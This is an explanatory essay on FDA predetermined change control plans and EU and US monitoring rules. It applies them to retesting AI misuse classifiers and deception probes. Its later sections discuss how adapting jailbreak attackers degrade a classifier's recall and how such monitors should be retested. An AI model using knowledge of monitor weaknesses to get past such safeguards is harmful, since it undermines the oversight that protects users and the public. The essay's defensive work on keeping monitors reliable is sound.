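The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled devices before manufacturers can sell them. A manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to apply again, which is slow for a model that needs retraining every few months. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to US device law. This section allows a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

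FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- **A description of modifications.** This lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software will make it automatically.
- **A modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
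- **An impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three elements.

The guidance is advice, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. An authorised plan has more force. The FDA warns that departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can seek to seize it. However, the plan permits updates without requiring them, so a manufacturer can leave a model whose performance is declining as it is without breaching the plan's provisions on updating.

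Several of the FDA's recommendations would suit any detector that a company updates repeatedly. One is that the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a model starts with a recall of 90%, and each update may lose up to 2 points from the previous version. After five updates, recall could be 80% even though every update passed. If recall must also stay within 5 points of the original, the third update to lose 2 points fails.

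If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and withhold the change. It can test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks what will trigger retraining, how the manufacturer will avoid overfitting to a test set it reuses, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version.

Even here, the FDA does not insist on temporal validation. It wants test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, but not necessarily from a later period. It does ask how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results represent current patients and care.

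### A worked example

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity (the medical term for recall) within a fixed margin of the original device's.

The FDA uses letters for the sensitivity and margin, so the numbers here are invented. If the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 5 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new model's sensitivity must be above 85%.

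| Test of the retrained model | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 of 300 unstable episodes detected | 89.3% | 85.3% to 92.3% | Pass |
| 89 of 100 unstable episodes detected | 89.0% | 81.4% to 93.7% | Fail |

The second test fails because it is too small, even though its sensitivity is almost the same. The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas a rule that blocked only statistically significant declines would be easier to pass with a small test.

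If the model passes and false alarms have fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, documents the change and releases the new version. In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, but the plan did not say how to test predictions, so the FDA would require a new application.

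### Unfinished US rules on performance after release

The FDA's broader guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices exists only in draft, and even the final version would be a set of recommendations. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document covering risk, data and user interfaces from development through use. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

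In 2025, the FDA also requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, after a meeting of its digital health advisers in November 2024. According to In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance measures, data sources, and what should trigger a response. The request did not require any monitoring.

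A year later, the FDA was still developing a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a US healthcare safety non-profit, had a contract to help. In November 2026, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and its chief executive gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

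Generative AI makes the gap between changing and decaying models harder to manage. The FDA has noted that medical devices may rely on models that change rapidly and often and are not medical devices. A hospital product could therefore behave differently because another company updated the language model it relies on. A deception probe sold by an outside vendor would have the same problem whenever the model it monitors changed.

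In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the model. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to outside updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

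The paper is not even draft guidance. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing quality rules require verification when a manufacturer changes a design, but generative AI can drift without a design change. Periodic benchmarking and clinicians' review of sampled outputs could address this. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also describes retesting against thresholds set in advance. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by November. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

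### Surveillance in Europe

European device law puts more weight on monitoring devices after sale. Under Articles 83 to 86 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have a surveillance system for each device, actively collect data on its performance and safety, and act on what it finds. The surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Manufacturers must update a safety report at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes, and at least every two years for the class below.

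These duties are binding, but a yearly report does not necessarily include a new test of accuracy. A manufacturer can fill much of the report with complaints, incidents and published studies. A broken alarm shows up in these sources sooner than a slow loss of calibration does, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a predicted risk of 20% should now be 15%.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the Act. The high-risk category includes many medical devices, whose providers can build this monitoring into their existing surveillance. The Article sets no retesting interval and does not require a comparison of performance between periods.

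Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. The Act makes an exception similar to the American change control plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

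As originally passed, the Act would have applied Article 72 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed dropping a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Older summaries give the original dates, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a better source for a manufacturer's deadline.

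### Whether monitoring happens

Public approval records contain little evidence that AI medical devices are monitored after release. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's summaries for 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. The true share of monitored devices may be higher, because manufacturers write these summaries at authorisation and can start monitoring later.

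Hospitals also check models themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey and found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single check, so the share that retests its models regularly is probably lower.

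The two studies measure different things, and neither shows how many devices have lost accuracy. But they suggest that recommending monitoring is not enough to make it routine. The FDA itself allows that some manufacturers may not have a monitoring plan. In its questions about change control plans, it asks whether manufacturers have a risk-based plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why they do not need one.

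Incident reports cannot fill the gap. Health Data Management reports that ECRI has extended its device-problem reporting network to cover AI and has begun receiving reports, but such a network depends on somebody noticing an error. The FDA recognises this difficulty when it asks how manufacturers will track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

### What binds the makers of AI detectors

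A misuse classifier that guards a general chatbot is not one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 72 would not normally apply to it. Article 55 is more relevant, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A classifier can fall under the law as one of the provider's safeguards against those risks.

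The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks, and to monitoring after release. They must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if events undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. This update requirement is the closest thing to a retesting schedule in the main AI rules. However, the chapter does not specify that tests use later data, so a company could support its update by repeating tests on old jailbreaks.

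California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. None of these requirements specifies a test for an ageing classifier. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has much in common with SB 53.

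Two government documents, neither of them binding, give more specific advice about retesting. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards recommend that developers plan how to reassess those safeguards after deployment, including how often and what would trigger an earlier check. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends monitoring systems in use and regularly assessing whether existing controls work. It also recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

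Companies also set rules for themselves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025 and since replaced, included a standard for safeguards on its more dangerous models. It required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted level of risk, then review performance "on a reasonable cadence". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a report on whether safeguards are sufficient and has an internal advisory group review it.

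| Rule or policy | Force | Retesting over time | How often | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but supports compliance with binding duties | Monitoring and updated risk reports | Reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The company, with outside evaluators in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | Review of the framework, with no set classifier test | At least once a year | The company |
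| UK institute's principles | Advice | Planned reassessment of safeguards | The developer decides | Mainly the developer |
| NIST framework | Advice | Monitoring and checks of controls | "Regularly" | Independent assessors or internal experts outside the front-line team |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Company policy, since replaced | Review of safeguards' performance | "On a reasonable cadence" | The company |

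These rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they more clearly cover a classifier for biological weapons than one for ordinary fraud. The Californian law could also cover agent monitors, because it also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### How far a change control plan would carry over

A company that makes detectors could adopt the FDA's format without waiting for a regulator. The table compares the patient monitor with a misuse classifier that its developer retrains every week. The entries for the classifier are invented.

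| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms | Retrain on newly confirmed attacks within existing policy categories |
| Change outside the plan | Predict instability before it begins | Cover a new category of harm |
| Test data | Patients kept out of development | Recent harmless traffic, archived attacks and new attacks, all kept out of training |
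| Pass mark | Sensitivity close to the original, with fewer false alarms | Minimum recall on old and new attacks, with false positives below 0.15% |
| Release | Updated label and notice to users | Numbered version, with the previous one ready to return |

A company that updates its classifier often can still use such a plan, since it is meant to authorise a series of changes in advance. The FDA will consider plans under which software updates a device automatically. The difficulty is finding enough cases to test each version. Suppose a classifier's recall is 95%, and the company must show that a new version is less than 5 points worse. If true recall has not changed and the 95% baseline is exact, the company needs about 150 independent attacks for an 80% chance of passing. At 100 new attacks a month, that would take six or seven weeks, far longer than each version stays in use.

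The plan could instead require only a quick release test for each version and apply the stricter standard to the updating procedure as a whole. A manufacturer that submits a change control plan already asks the FDA to judge a procedure, so this would extend that approach.

The FDA's comparison to the original version has a deeper problem when there are attackers. The original is a reasonable minimum standard for the patient monitor, which has none. But suppose a misuse classifier caught 95% of attacks at release, and attackers have since adapted so that it would now catch only 60%. A new version that caught 62% would beat the original but still miss more than a third of attacks. The pass mark for new attacks should therefore be a fixed level of recall, chosen before the test.

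Specific changes are also harder to describe in advance. A company cannot list next month's jailbreaks, but it can limit the plan to attacks within existing policy categories. It also needs an emergency procedure for blocking a working jailbreak the day it starts to spread, after checking the update on recent harmless traffic. The company can then complete the full test by a fixed deadline and withdraw the update if it fails.

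Unlike the American device plan, the plan would have to require retesting even when nobody has changed the detector. Retesting should happen on set dates, such as the end of each quarter, and after any change to the watched model. An outside vendor would need a contract that guarantees notice of such changes, a mechanism the FDA has asked device manufacturers about.

The regulator's clearance is the hardest element to reproduce. A manufacturer that ignores its plan may lose the right to sell its device, whereas an AI company generally needs no authorisation for its classifier. California's law offers a partial substitute, because the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework. If the company wrote a retesting schedule and pass marks into that framework, they would become enforceable. But the law also gives the company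 a reason to keep the wording vague, and the company can amend the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

An outside evaluator could supply some of the missing discipline by keeping the test data and checking the results against the pass marks. The plan should also name the person who can act on a failure. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's chief executive asked "Who has the authority?" about hospitals that introduce AI. A hospital can often switch off a faulty model and return to ordinary care, but switching off a misuse classifier leaves the model it monitors without that protection. The person in charge therefore needs the power to restore an earlier version of the classifier, add human review or restrict access to the monitored model.
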